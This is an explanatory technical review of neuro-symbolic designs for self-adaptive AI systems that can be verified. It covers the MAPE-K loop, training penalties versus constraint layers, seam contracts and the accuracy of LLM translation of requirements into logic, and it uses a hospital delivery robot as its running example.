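# Neuro-symbolic architectures for verifiable self-adaptation in AI systems: benefits and limitations

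## What self-adaptation, neural and symbolic parts, and verification mean

A self-adaptive system monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own behaviour or parts to keep meeting its goals. For example, a robot that delivers medicines along hospital corridors may have a speed limit that its engineers set for dry floors. On a freshly mopped floor, its wheels grip less and it needs a longer distance to stop, so at that speed it could hit a patient. Calling an engineer every time a floor gets wet would defeat the purpose of the robot, so it has to change the limit itself. But the hospital or an inspector must be able to check the new limit before people in the corridor depend on it.

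Neuro-symbolic architectures are meant to meet both demands. They combine neural networks, which pick out patterns in data such as camera images, with explicit rules and programs that reason over them. In a self-adaptive system, designers hope that most changes will be to the explicit part, where people and software can examine them.

### Learned components and symbolic components

A learned component, usually a neural network, is a part whose behaviour comes from training data. For example, nobody can describe how a wet floor looks under every lamp and on every kind of tile, so engineers collect pictures of wet and dry floors, label them, and use them to train a network. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs mostly match the labels. The network can then classify unlabelled pictures, including those with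 half-dried puddles or patches of glare.

The trouble starts when the network changes, for example when the robot retrains it after a near miss. An engineer who compares the old and new versions will find that many numbers have shifted slightly, but can't tell from those differences which floors the robot will now treat differently. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, have worked on this problem for years, and two leading teams have adopted less ambitious goals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks and now favours work likely to help safety within about eighteen months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision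 for Interpretability*.

Weights are partly interpretable, though. Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, and their neuron-based methods helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models. Still, finding a suspicious neuron reveals much less about what changed than reading a changed rule does. Repair is even less precise. According to DARPA's *ANSR*, the US defence research agency's programme on assured neuro-symbolic learning, engineers can repair a defect in a state-of-the-art learned system only by retraining it, with no guarantee that the defect goes away.

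A symbolic component works on explicit rules, logic, plans or programs that people and solvers can read. The robot's speed rule is one: on a wet floor, drive no faster than the wet-floor limit. A solver is a program that decides whether logical formulas can all be true together and returns an example when they can. To check the speed rule, an engineer first needs a specification, a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. Here it might require the robot always to stop before it reaches an obstacle that it has seen. The engineer then gives the solver the speed rule, a description of how the robot brakes on a wet floor, and the negation of the specification, which describes a collision. If all of these can be true together, the solver returns a counterexample: a particular speed, grip and distance at which the robot obeys its rule and hits the obstacle anyway. If they cannot,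 the rule prevents that collision in every case the description covers. (On hard problems a solver may also run out of time and settle nothing.)

This kind of search is far beyond what a careful reader could do by hand. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that solvers can handle problems with millions of variables.

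A robot built entirely from rules would have the same problems as the expert systems of the 1980s, which stored specialists' knowledge as hand-written rules. Those systems worked on the cases their developers had foreseen but were brittle outside them. For example, a rule about water does not cover spilled rice, which is also slippery. Each new exception could also clash with existing rules, so a rule base became harder to extend as it grew, a difficulty that neuro-symbolic systems share. Logic also doesn't help turn a camera image into the symbol "wet".

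So each part makes up for a weakness of the other. An engineer can trace the robot's decision to slow down back to the symbol "wet" and the rule that mentions it. But as Marra and colleagues note, such a trace is faithful to the symbolic computation and doesn't explain how the network produced the symbol.

### The MAPE-K loop

The standard model of self-adaptation comes from IBM. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, argued that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to configure and repair, and proposed systems that manage themselves according to goals set by an administrator. Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president of research, had introduced the idea in 2001 and named it after the autonomic nervous system, which governs heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. In Kephart and Chess's design, a manager monitors and adjusts an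 ordinary piece of hardware or software. The field still uses this division. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, distinguish the managed system, which does the job the user cares about, from the managing system, which adapts it. In the hospital, the software that drives the robot is the managed system, and the software that rewrites the speed rule is part of the managing system.

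The managing system runs a loop that engineers call MAPE-K: monitor, analyse, plan and execute, over shared knowledge. On the wet corridor it goes like this:

- **Monitor.** The wheel sensors register slipping and the camera network outputs "wet". The monitor writes both into the shared knowledge, next to the map, the current rules and the robot's goals.
- **Analyse.** The analyser works out the stopping distance on the slippery floor, finds that the present speed rule no longer meets the goal, and evaluates the alternatives, such as a lower limit or a detour.
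- **Plan.** The planner picks the lower limit and prepares the switch: slow down first, then replace the rule.
- **Execute.** The executor carries out the switch, and the loop begins again. When the floor dries, the same steps can bring the old limit back.

These four steps do not require a check of the plan before the robot acts on it. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension, MAPLE-K, that adds a "Legitimate" step between planning and execution, in which the system verifies and validates the safety of the plan. The extension comes from RoboSAPIENS, a European research project. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026), the project works with four robots. One is a mobile robot that plans routes on a map and steers around moving obstacles as part of a fleet, similar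 to the hospital example.

The loop is a reference model, and builders do not always keep its parts separate. Engineers can develop and verify a managing system on its own if it runs separately, behind a clear interface. But *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) found that a separate manager added too much delay on a cheap ground robot without a graphics processor. The robot's designers instead ran the loop inside its control cycle and accepted the loss of modularity. A small robot may therefore have to give up some of the separation that makes verification easier.

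### What a system can change about itself

"The robot changed itself" can mean four quite different things, and they differ in how much anyone can check.

It can change its weights, for example by retraining the camera network on pictures of a newly tiled ward. This is the hardest change to inspect, for the reasons above.

The system can change its rules, as with the speed limit. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) reviewed 109 studies of self-adaptive systems that used machine learning and found that they used it mostly to update adaptation rules and policies and to manage resources.

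A third possibility is a new plan, such as a route that avoids the wet corridor, or a new program, such as new code for computing the braking distance. Plans and programs are explicit, so a solver can check them, though a long program takes far more effort to check than a single rule.

Finally, the system can change the specification itself. When the robot changes only its speed rule, the requirement to stop in time stays fixed, and an inspector can check the new rule against it. If the robot may also relax the requirement, say because deliveries are running late, the new rule can pass simply because the requirement is weaker. Sartaj and colleagues list updating requirements at run time, without losing consistency or safety, among the field's open problems. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, expect the specifications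 of learned components to evolve along with the model, its training data and the conditions of use, and recommend keeping them under version control. Version control at least lets an inspector see which version of a requirement a given proof refers to.

One adaptation can involve several of these at once. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) builds on a framework that places logical rules and a causal model inside the MAPE-K loop. The rules help explain why a violation occurred, and the causal model supports what-if questions. The results of this explicit reasoning then guide the retraining of a neural network that makes the operational decisions, so part of the change is stored in the network's weights.

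### Four ways of checking, and what each can establish

Testing means running the system on chosen cases and observing what happens. A failed test proves that a fault exists, but passing tests prove only that the system worked in the cases tried, which are always finite in number. Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to be especially hard to test because designers cannot foresee the environments in which they will run. They suggested running a new component alongside an older, trusted one for a while.

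Statistical assurance estimates how often the system fails. If three hundred independent trials all pass, a statistician can state with ninety-five per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a hundred, provided that the trials resemble the conditions of use. A self-adaptive system adapts because conditions have changed, so results from dry corridors are weak evidence of how it will perform in the wet one. Engineers call such a change distribution shift, meaning that the data the system meets in use come to differ from the data used in its training and trials.

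Run-time checking examines the system while it works and can block an action that would break a rule. Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. Rewards and penalties during training encourage a robot's network to drive slowly on wet floors, but the network may still drive fast when that serves its other training objectives. A separate layer that inspects every speed command can block the fast ones. This check establishes that the current action respects the specification, provided the sensors report the situation correctly. It can also come too late, because if the monitor first detects the water when the robot is already crossing it at full speed, no safe action is left. The threshold at which a monitor should step in often has to come from testing, and Zheng and colleagues stress that such a threshold is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee.

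Formal verification is a proof that a model of the system meets a specification in every case the model covers. The proof may be about probabilities, which makes it easy to confuse with a statistical estimate. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent that has to visit goals on a grid in a fixed order. Each move goes the intended way with a probability of 0.7, and slides to the left or the right with a probability of 0.15 each. A large language model writes a short, readable list of rules for moving. Before each run, a program called a model checker computes the worst-case probability, over all behaviour the list allows, that the agent meets each requirement. In the paper's running example, the stored list reaches the second goal before the third with a probability of 0.793 on a new map.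 The requirement is 0.8, so the system rejects the list and has a new one written, which passes with 0.822. These figures are calculated from the model, not estimated from trials, and they hold for a real robot only if it slips about as often as the model assumes.

Every proof is likewise relative to a specification and a model of the world. A proof that the new speed rule prevents collisions assumes a minimum amount of grip, brakes that respond in time, and a camera network that outputs "wet" when the floor is wet. If spilled oil reduces grip below that minimum, the robot can slide into a wall even though the proof is still valid. The specification can also leave out something its writers wanted. Marra and colleagues warn that a system may provably satisfy its formal specification and still not behave as the user intended.

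This dependence matters more now that proofs are easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of verification that used to take experts years. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved to writing the specification and choosing the model and its assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it also follows from what a proof is.

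### The claimed benefits

Advocates of neuro-symbolic self-adaptation claim that the changes a system makes to itself will be local, readable, checkable and reversible. These claims need to be tested. DARPA presents its own expectations as a hypothesis and "posits" that systems combining learning with symbolic reasoning will generalise to new situations and provide evidence for assurance.

A local change alters only one identifiable part of a system. Gheibi and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a way to keep adaptation in separate elements that engineers can analyse and modify. A local change may still have wider effects. For example, a robot that slows down arrives later and may keep a nurse or another robot waiting. Kephart and Chess similarly observed that tuning one subsystem of a large software system can have unexpected effects on the whole.

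A person can read and understand a handful of rules, but probably not several thousand. Marra and colleagues call neuro-symbolic models interpretable by design only when the symbolic reasoning is bounded and each symbol means the same thing in the network as in the rules.

A change is checkable if someone can compare it with a specification before it takes effect. The wet-floor rule is easy to check this way. It is less clear what happens when a system makes many changes, each correct on its own, or when a change is needed in the corridor before the check can finish.

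The claim that a system can reverse its own changes goes back to the beginning of the field. Kephart and Chess imagined an accounting system that installs an upgrade, finds faulty output within minutes, returns to the old version at once, and sends a developer a report on the module most likely to have caused the fault. Reversing a rule change is simple because the old rule is still stored. Engineers can also restore a saved copy of a network's weights, but the network then loses everything else it has learned since. Removing one unwanted piece of learning is much harder. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge in a network without removing it. Restoring old rules or weights also cannot undo a collision that has already happened.

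## Dividing the system into learned and symbolic parts

Before a robot can change itself in ways that people can check, its designers have to decide which jobs go to neural networks, which go to rules, and what passes between the two. Many companies already split their products this way without calling them neuro-symbolic. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) observe in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that mature industrial software usually surrounds its networks with hand-written code that holds the domain knowledge and applies the logic. They consider this "glue code" brittle and want to replace it with more principled connections.

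### Kautz's types

The usual names for these connections come from a list of types in computer scientist Henry Kautz's lecture *The Third AI Summer*. *Neuro-Symbolic Architectures* (Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) writes each type as a formula, adds another type, and rates them all based on the literature. In the formulas below, f is a network and g is a symbolic program.

In the arrangement closest to the hospital robot, a symbolic program calls a network, written as y = g(x, f(z)). The program g works on the symbolic context x and passes raw input z to the network f when it needs the network's output. In the Go-playing system AlphaGo, for example, a tree search lays out possible moves and a network estimates how good each resulting position is. On the robot, the speed rules would call the camera network to check whether the floor is wet. An inspector can later read every rule that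 changed and every output the network returned. But if retraining changes what the network classifies as wet, the robot will slow down in different places even though no rule has changed.

The roles can also be swapped, with a network f calling a solver g: y = f(x, g(z)). Bougzime and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that normally follows a learned policy. When something unexpected blocks an aisle, it calls a pathfinding program and feeds the resulting route back into the policy. Each route is easy to check, but the robot also learns when to call the solver, and this is stored in the network's weights. After an update, it might stop calling the solver at some blocked aisles, and no rule would reveal this in advance. Chiatti and colleagues see a similar weakness in language models that use software tools, since a model can pick the wrong tool or misread its result even when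 the tools work correctly.

In a third arrangement, which Kautz writes as Neuro | Symbolic, the two parts pass results back and forth. Suppose a car's network reports a stop sign in the middle of a motorway. A reasoner with rules about where signs belong flags the conflict, and the network processes the scene again. This repeats until their results agree or they reach a maximum number of rounds. *An Overview of Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks for Software Development* (Ferrante, Forti and Soldani, 2026) uses the same label for a simpler arrangement, in which a network outputs facts and a symbolic layer reasons over them. Six of the nine well-documented open-source frameworks it compares work this way. People can read the facts, the rules and any flagged conflicts, but if the conflicts are also used to retrain the network, they can't read the resulting changes inside it.

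Designers can instead build the rules into training. They may add a penalty for breaking a rule, or let a symbolic program label the training examples. In both cases an inspector can read what went into training, but the finished network contains no readable rule, and adding a new one requires retraining. Bougzime and colleagues also describe a neuron that computes a rule directly. In their example, a neuron in a loan-approval network raises the risk score sharply when the collateral is worth too little. That rule stays readable, but weights determine how its output affects the rest of the network.

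Bougzime and colleagues add a type they call fibring, which puts several networks under one symbolic coordinator. Their example is a city with separate networks for traffic, energy use and air quality. If the traffic forecast implies more pollution than the rules allow, the coordinator detects the conflict and steers the networks towards a common plan, such as different traffic-light timings. An inspector can read the coordinator's rules and see which conflicts it resolved, but cannot see why one network's forecasts have drifted since last month.

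Researchers don't always use these names the same way. Ferrante and colleagues place PYLON, a framework that turns constraints written in Python into training penalties, under the type that Bougzime and colleagues use only for symbolic labelling. A builder comparing products should therefore ask what the learned and symbolic parts exchange while the system runs, rather than rely on the type's name.

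### Training penalties and explicit layers

A training penalty works by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L = L_task + λ · L_symbolic

Suppose the robot's network outputs a speed. The task term measures how far that speed is from the speeds good drivers chose, and the symbolic term grows as the speed rises above the wet-floor limit. Training minimises the weighted sum of the two, so the network can learn to exceed the limit slightly if this improves the task term enough. The weight λ determines how much improvement is enough. The penalty applies only during training, so nothing compares the robot's speed with the limit afterwards.

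An explicit layer stays in the running system and changes the network's output to a value that satisfies the constraint, usually the nearest one. If the limit is 0.4 metres per second and the network outputs 0.7, the layer changes it to 0.4. When the constraint consists of several interlocking equations, the layer has to solve a small optimisation problem for every output.

Researchers have compared training penalties with correction layers on numerical prediction problems. *ENFORCE* (2025) tested both on a curve-fitting task with an upper and a lower bound. On 300 test samples, the penalty removed all violations of the lower bound but left the upper bound violated at a rate of 4 per cent. A network with a layer that corrects each output to within a small tolerance of the bounds was about as accurate as the penalty-trained network. *PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026) also reports nearly identical prediction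 errors for the two methods, but the penalty-trained network's violations were orders of magnitude larger.

Enforcing constraints can make predictions less accurate, though. In one problem in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025), the layer cut the average violation to about 0.0000002, compared with 0.2 for the best-fitting penalty. But the layer's mean squared error was 0.11, compared with 0.0024 for that penalty. In another problem, the layer enforced the constraints just as tightly and fitted the data better than a network with no constraints. Layers that correct an output in many small steps can also take up most of the computing time as problems grow, according to *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026).

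For self-adaptation, the bigger problem with penalties is that they can fail on inputs outside the training distribution, which are often the reason a robot has to adapt. According to *DiffSlack* (2026), their success depends on how well the training data cover the conditions of use, and *LMI-Net* (2026) points out that they give no guarantee, especially for such inputs. An explicit limit is also much easier to change. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 means editing one number, whereas a penalty-trained network needs retraining and new tests. This advantage is inferred from the design, since the experiments above involve applications like distillation columns, not machines that rewrite their own limits.

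An explicit layer is still only as reliable as the labels it receives, and reasoning over explicit rules can be slow. Ferrante and colleagues rate two of the frameworks that keep rules as logic programs, DeepProbLog and NeurASP, as low in scalability because the number of cases to work through grows quickly. Frameworks that turn rules into penalties avoid much of this problem, but they measure how well a rule is satisfied instead of whether it is true or false, so the network doesn't learn exactly the rule the engineer wrote. Software maintenance also matters when choosing a framework. For six of the nine frameworks, the latest code change that Ferrante and colleagues recorded dates from 2024 or earlier.

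Chiatti and colleagues place such methods on a scale of assurances, one of four scales in their RAIL principles (reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning). Networks trained without any requirements are at the weak end and need checking from outside. Soft or hard constraints during learning are in the middle, as are layers that give forbidden outputs a probability of zero. Networks whose structure makes a violation impossible are at the strong end. For example, some physics networks are built so that rotating the input rotates the prediction with it, whatever the weights. Engineers can also verify a network or filter its outputs after training.

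The scale raises the question of which assurances survive an update, which matters a great deal for a system that keeps learning. A property that comes from the network's structure holds for any weights, so retraining can't remove it, but engineers have to test after every update for properties that training only encouraged, because those may disappear. Chiatti and colleagues describe their scales as purely qualitative and say that practical use will require formal definitions and metrics, so nobody can yet use the scale to calculate how much safer one design is than another.

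### Seam contracts

Even a clean division leaves a weak spot where a network's output turns into a fact that rules rely on. The label "wet" may arrive without any indication of how old it is or how sure the network was. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, propose to put a checkpoint there, which they call a symbolic seam. They want to contain an effect that software engineers know as "changing anything changes everything": in a system trained as one piece, a small change in one place can alter behaviour anywhere, so every change calls for a full round of tests. They define a seam φ as a function:

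φ : T_in × C⁽ᵛ⁾ → T_out × Status × Trace

It takes version v of a set of constraints and an object of a declared type. It returns an object, a status such as accepted or rejected, and a record of the evidence.

Schuler (2026), in *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, develops this into a "seam contract" for self-adaptive systems, as a doctoral project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). The contract has four elements. For the hospital robot's camera, with invented numbers, they might look like this:

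| Element | Contents for the wet-floor contract |
|---|---|
| Typed boundary object | Floor state (wet, dry or unknown), corridor segment, confidence from 0 to 1, time of the picture, version of the network |
| Versioned constraint bundle (version 7) | "Dry" counts only with a confidence of at least 0.95; the picture is at most 0.3 seconds old; the network is version 3.2; the perception team is responsible for the confidence figures |
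| Run-time monitor | Checks each object against version 7 before the speed rule uses it; if a check fails, the robot treats the floor as wet |
| Decision trace | The object, the bundle version, the result of each check, any fallback, and the speed limit that followed |

Suppose the network outputs "dry" with a confidence of 0.97, but the robot's computer is busy and the message reaches the speed rule 0.6 seconds after the camera took the picture. At one metre per second, the robot has rolled 60 centimetres and may be on a different stretch of floor. The monitor rejects the message because it is too old, the robot applies the wet-floor limit, and the trace records the reason. An engineer who later investigates why the robot drove slowly along a dry corridor will see that the message was late, and won't retrain a network that was right.

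The contract is also meant to limit revalidation, which means repeating tests or proofs after a part changes. If the engineers replace version 3.2 of the network with version 3.3, bundle 7 rejects the new version, so they have to write bundle 8, which puts the change on record. The bundle links to everything that depends on it: the confidence tests, the monitor's thresholds, and the braking proof, which assumes that the label "wet" is accurate. The software that books lifts is not linked to the bundle, so it keeps its approval. Schuler calls the items that need rechecking the revalidation frontier.

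So far this is a research plan without results. KIT published it in July 2026 as a preprint for the doctoral symposium of a software architecture conference. Schuler has yet to build the planned toolkit, seamKIT, or try it on its two test cases, a simulated perception system and a company assistant based on a language model. The evaluation will compare the computed frontier with one drawn up by hand, measure the delay that the monitors add, and count the regressions that the localised checks miss. The regression count matters most, because it is easy to make a frontier small by leaving out things that needed checking.

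Schuler acknowledges that too few seams can leave important assumptions hidden and let changes spread, while too many make the contracts a burden to write, run and maintain. Contracts can also give a false impression of precision. The monitor can read a timestamp directly, but checking whether a confidence of 0.95 means being right 95 times in 100 requires statistics from many labelled pictures. The figure in the contract looks equally exact with or without those statistics.

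The most serious doubt is about changes that don't affect the data format. A new network may output the same fields as the old one but make different mistakes, such as missing puddles under fluorescent light. Under the robot's contract, someone at least has to check the new network because its version number changes. But if a hospital fits new lamps, the same network starts to fail without any field changing. Schuler therefore accepts localised revalidation only when the relevant assumptions still hold, or when engineers have recorded the change and traced it through the links. Hidden shifts may still need broader tests.

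Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, are more optimistic on this point. They describe a Bosch design for a screw-fastening robot in which most facts carry a source and a confidence. A vision model estimates the screw's thread size with a confidence of 0.70, while the thread size of the hole comes from the design files with a confidence of 1.00. The robot looks up the maximum torque for that thread and material in a table and gets 0.6 newton metres. If screws repeatedly go in crooked, learning can lower the entry to 0.55, subject to an expert's review. Anyone can read that change, but the same experience also adjusts the weights of the perception and motor networks. Several perception systems can fill in the same format, and Wickramarachchi et al. conclude that the choice between them doesn't affect later stages. Schuler's objection applies here,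 since those systems would make different errors. The proposal contains no measurements that could show whether the choice affects later stages.

Zheng and colleagues would let engineers skip full re-verification under stricter conditions. The new component has to meet the same contracts, and the translation of its output into symbols has to preserve what later reasoning needs, such as positions, times and uncertainty. They warn that an error in that translation can pass the format check and still invalidate the reasoning that follows. They also want interfaces to specify units and coordinate systems, and to let a network output "unknown" instead of guessing.

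### NeuroStrata's three levels

A seam contract covers one hand-off. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroStrata*, propose a layout for a whole autonomous vehicle, with perception on one side and planning and control on the other. Each side has three levels, and each level has its own specifications:

| Level | Perception | Planning and control |
|---|---|---|
| High, symbolic only | Graph of objects and their relations; a pedestrian and a vehicle never occupy the same space | Mission planner; the vehicle stays on its permitted route |
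| Middle, mixed | Map of lanes and drivable areas; detected objects fit the road layout | Local planner; the path avoids obstacles within 2 metres |
| Low, mixed | Combined sensor readings; error of at most 0.1 metres | Steering and throttle; the steering angle stays within physical limits |

At design time, the specifications at the top level shape the components below. In use, information also flows upwards, as new sensor data refine the map, the graph and eventually the symbolic programs. Theorem provers and model checkers verify the top level. Tests, run-time monitors and approximate analysis check the lower levels, which contain neural networks. Zheng and colleagues claim formal guarantees across all three levels, which seems too strong for the lower two because they rely largely on testing and monitoring.

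NeuroStrata presents a vision and one preliminary case study. The case study used specifications in temporal logic, which describes the order of events, to train a network that turns videos into graphs of objects and relations. NeuroStrata reports better results than existing methods on three datasets. However, the specifications served only as a training signal, and the case study did not test adaptation while the system was in use.

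The upward flow also raises the question of whether learned components should be able to change the rules, because NeuroStrata lets the system adapt specifications in the perception part as it runs. *CRAFT* (2026), a control framework for robots that do repeated jobs at one site, instead keeps the site's declared rules in a separate store. Every learned component must follow these rules, and none can relax them. A forbidden zone stays forbidden even if a robot takes a short cut through it and arrives safely. *CRAFT* also separates the kinds of failure, so that a component that learns requirements can ignore a jammed motor instead of inferring a rule from it. The stricter approach looks safer for a hospital, but a person has to correct any rule that is wrong.

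### Where to draw the boundary

Boundaries require engineers to write contracts, and Schuler and colleagues concede that a system trained end to end can perform better because it exploits connections between parts that a boundary cuts. They suggest several signs that a boundary is still justified: safety or policy depends on the hand-off, the rules behind it change often, uncertainty in the output affects decisions, auditors need a record, or engineers expect to replace a component.

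The hand-off from the robot's camera to its speed rule meets all of these. It would make little sense to divide the system inside the camera network, between the layers that respond to edges and those that respond to puddles. Nobody could write down what the numbers passing between those layers should satisfy, and a contract has to specify at least that. Zheng and colleagues apply a similar test to formal verification, which they would use where engineers can state a property precisely and where it makes a difference to safety.

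Designers can also consider which changes the system will probably have to make. If the hospital revises its speed limits every few months, they belong in rules, even if a network could learn them. Changes in how wet floors look will have to go into weights, and the contract has to require new tests each time. Some parts can combine learning with rules. A controller that adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second to keep the wheels from slipping may have no time for a full contract check at every step, so its designers could leave it as one learned piece and put a simple explicit cap on the speed it outputs.

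## Turning requirements into rules a solver can check

Hospitals write their safety requirements in ordinary language, such as "Robots must go slowly on wet floors." A solver can't use that sentence until someone turns it into a formula, and a mistake in the formula undermines every later check. Engineers trained in logic usually do this by hand, which is slow and expensive. Researchers now want language models to do it, partly because a self-adaptive system could then write new rules without waiting for an engineer.

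### From a sentence to a formula

First-order logic describes objects, their properties and the relations between them. In it, the wet-floor requirement might look like this:

∀r ∀f ((robot(r) ∧ wet(f) ∧ on(r, f)) → speed(r) ≤ 0.4)

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if ... then". The formula means that for every r and f, if r is a robot, f is a wet stretch of floor and r is on f, then r moves at no more than 0.4 metres per second. The translator had to decide two things the sentence left open. "Slowly" is now an exact number, and the limit applies only once the robot is on the wet floor, so the robot may drive onto it at full speed.

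For requirements about the order of events, engineers usually use linear temporal logic, whose main operators Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) explain in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. G p means that p always holds, F p that p holds eventually, and p U q that p holds until q does. "When something blocks the way, the robot must stand still until the way is clear" could become:

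G (blocked → (still U clear))

This formula has two faults. Under the standard definition of U, the way has to become clear at some point, so a robot that waits all night behind a parked bed breaks the rule. It also requires the robot to be still at the moment something blocks its way, which a moving robot can't do.

Linear temporal logic cannot express explicit timings, such as a response within five seconds, so *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which tests translation on industrial requirements, left out requirements that contain them. A braking deadline needs a richer logic that can express durations, and accuracy figures for linear temporal logic may not carry over to it.

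### A pipeline that derives rules from goals

*Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, by a group at the Hasso Plattner Institute, describes a pipeline in which a language model tries to work out which rules would achieve a broad goal, rather than only translating single sentences. The pipeline is meant to run when the group's earlier adaptation loop detects that conditions have changed. A human expert then states goals and principles in ordinary language, and the model processes them in four steps.

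The model first breaks the goal down into candidate causes, or conditions that could help bring it about. For the goal of responding correctly to a sudden obstacle, one candidate cause is that the driver brakes hard. The model then merges overlapping causes, translates each remaining one into first-order logic using a fixed grammar, and briefly explains its choices. Finally, it looks for necessary causes, without which the goal is impossible, and sufficient sets of causes, which guarantee the goal.

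Necessity and sufficiency have exact definitions in logic. Let K be the background knowledge, here traffic law and physics, and let E be the goal. The symbol ⊨ means "implies":

- A set of causes S is sufficient if K ∪ S ⊨ E.
- A cause c is necessary if K ∪ {¬c} ⊨ ¬E.

A solver could test the formulas for necessity and sufficiency. The Potsdam group instead had the language model judge the causes in ordinary language, arguing that such models reason better that way. Its results therefore apply to the English sentences and may not hold for the formulas.

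The new formulas should then go through a verification engine with three stages. The first checks that a formula follows the grammar and that its terms correspond to real parts of the system. The second looks for contradictions with existing rules, and the third checks that required safety properties still hold. Only rules that pass all three would enter the knowledge base. However, the group has published results only for the writing of rules, not for the engine, and lists solver-based detection of conflicts between new and existing rules as future work.

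The group used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, at every step of the experiment. The background knowledge came from a published formalisation of German traffic law and a basic set of physical constraints, such as limits on braking distance. The group had ChatGPT extend both, so another language model wrote some of the principles meant to constrain GPT-4o mini.

There were two goals: merging into heavy traffic, and keeping a constant speed on a stretch of highway. The model produced eight candidate causes for each, and merging reduced these to four and six. It then tested the four merging causes for necessity in two ways, with different results:

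| Cause of a successful merge | Judged individually | Removed from the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in control and aware of traffic | Necessary | Necessary |
| Safe and lawful speed | Necessary | Necessary |
| Enough distance, nobody overtaking on the right | Not necessary | Necessary |
| Traffic allows merging, no sudden obstacles | Not necessary | Necessary |

Both tests check whether the car can still merge without a given cause. The group attributes their different results to some causes becoming indispensable only in combination with others. But each of the four "minimal necessary sets" it lists contains a single cause, so this can't explain the difference. The only sufficient set the model found contains all four causes, which agrees with the second test. The first test was therefore probably wrong to classify enough distance from other cars as unnecessary.

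In the highway scenario the two tests agree, but the sufficient sets are strange. One consists of driver control, a lawful speed, enough grip and no obstacles. The other replaces "no obstacles" with "no sudden changes in traffic conditions". If the second set guaranteed the goal, a car could safely hold its speed with an obstacle in its lane.

The translations are worse. "Driver maintains control of the vehicle" became:

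∀x (¬collide(x) ← sd_front(x) ∧ sd_rear(x) ∧ ¬lane_change(x))

The arrow points left, so the formula means that a car does not collide if it has a safe distance in front and behind and is not changing lanes. The formula no longer includes control. Merging normally involves a lane change, so the rule doesn't apply when a car merges.

"Sufficient distance from other vehicles to merge safely" became:

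∀x (sd_front(x) ∧ sd_rear(x) ← ¬dense(x))

This means a car has safe distances whenever traffic is not dense. The goal was to merge into heavy traffic, where this rule doesn't apply either. The formula also turns the original requirement to keep a distance into an assertion that the distance exists. Together, the two formulas imply that a car that stays in its lane in light traffic never collides with anything, even a tree that has fallen across the road.

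The group nevertheless concludes that the model keeps "both meaning and structure intact", though it acknowledges that the results depend heavily on how the prompts are worded and which regulations are supplied. Newer models might do much better, but two scenarios without an error rate can't show how well the pipeline works with any model.

### How often translations are right

A formula can be well formed and still mean the wrong thing. *LTLGuard* (2026) improved small language models with grammar checks and relevant examples. With its full set of aids, Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, wrote well-formed formulas 92.8 per cent of the time, but only 38.5 per cent of its formulas had the expected meaning. A model twice as large reached 78.6 per cent on meaning. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found the same gap across many studies, and none with an error rate in meaning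 below 10 per cent for open-ended tasks.

Newer models do better on short, clear sentences. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) has two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each write formulas at two randomness settings. A program then finds sequences of events that one formula allows and the others forbid, language models judge which of these fit the sentence's meaning, and the formulas go back for revision. On a set of robot instructions, 87.8 per cent of the final formulas were logically equivalent to the reference answers. This rose to 96.4 per cent after the researchers removed or reworded ambiguous sentences. A single model given five worked examples averaged 93.4 per cent on the same cleaned set, so the full procedure added three percentage points.

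One of the ambiguous sentences was "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places. It is unclear whether the robot may pass through AP2 on its way to AP1. Another problem with the test data was that, in one of the four collections, 76 per cent of the test items also appeared in the training data.

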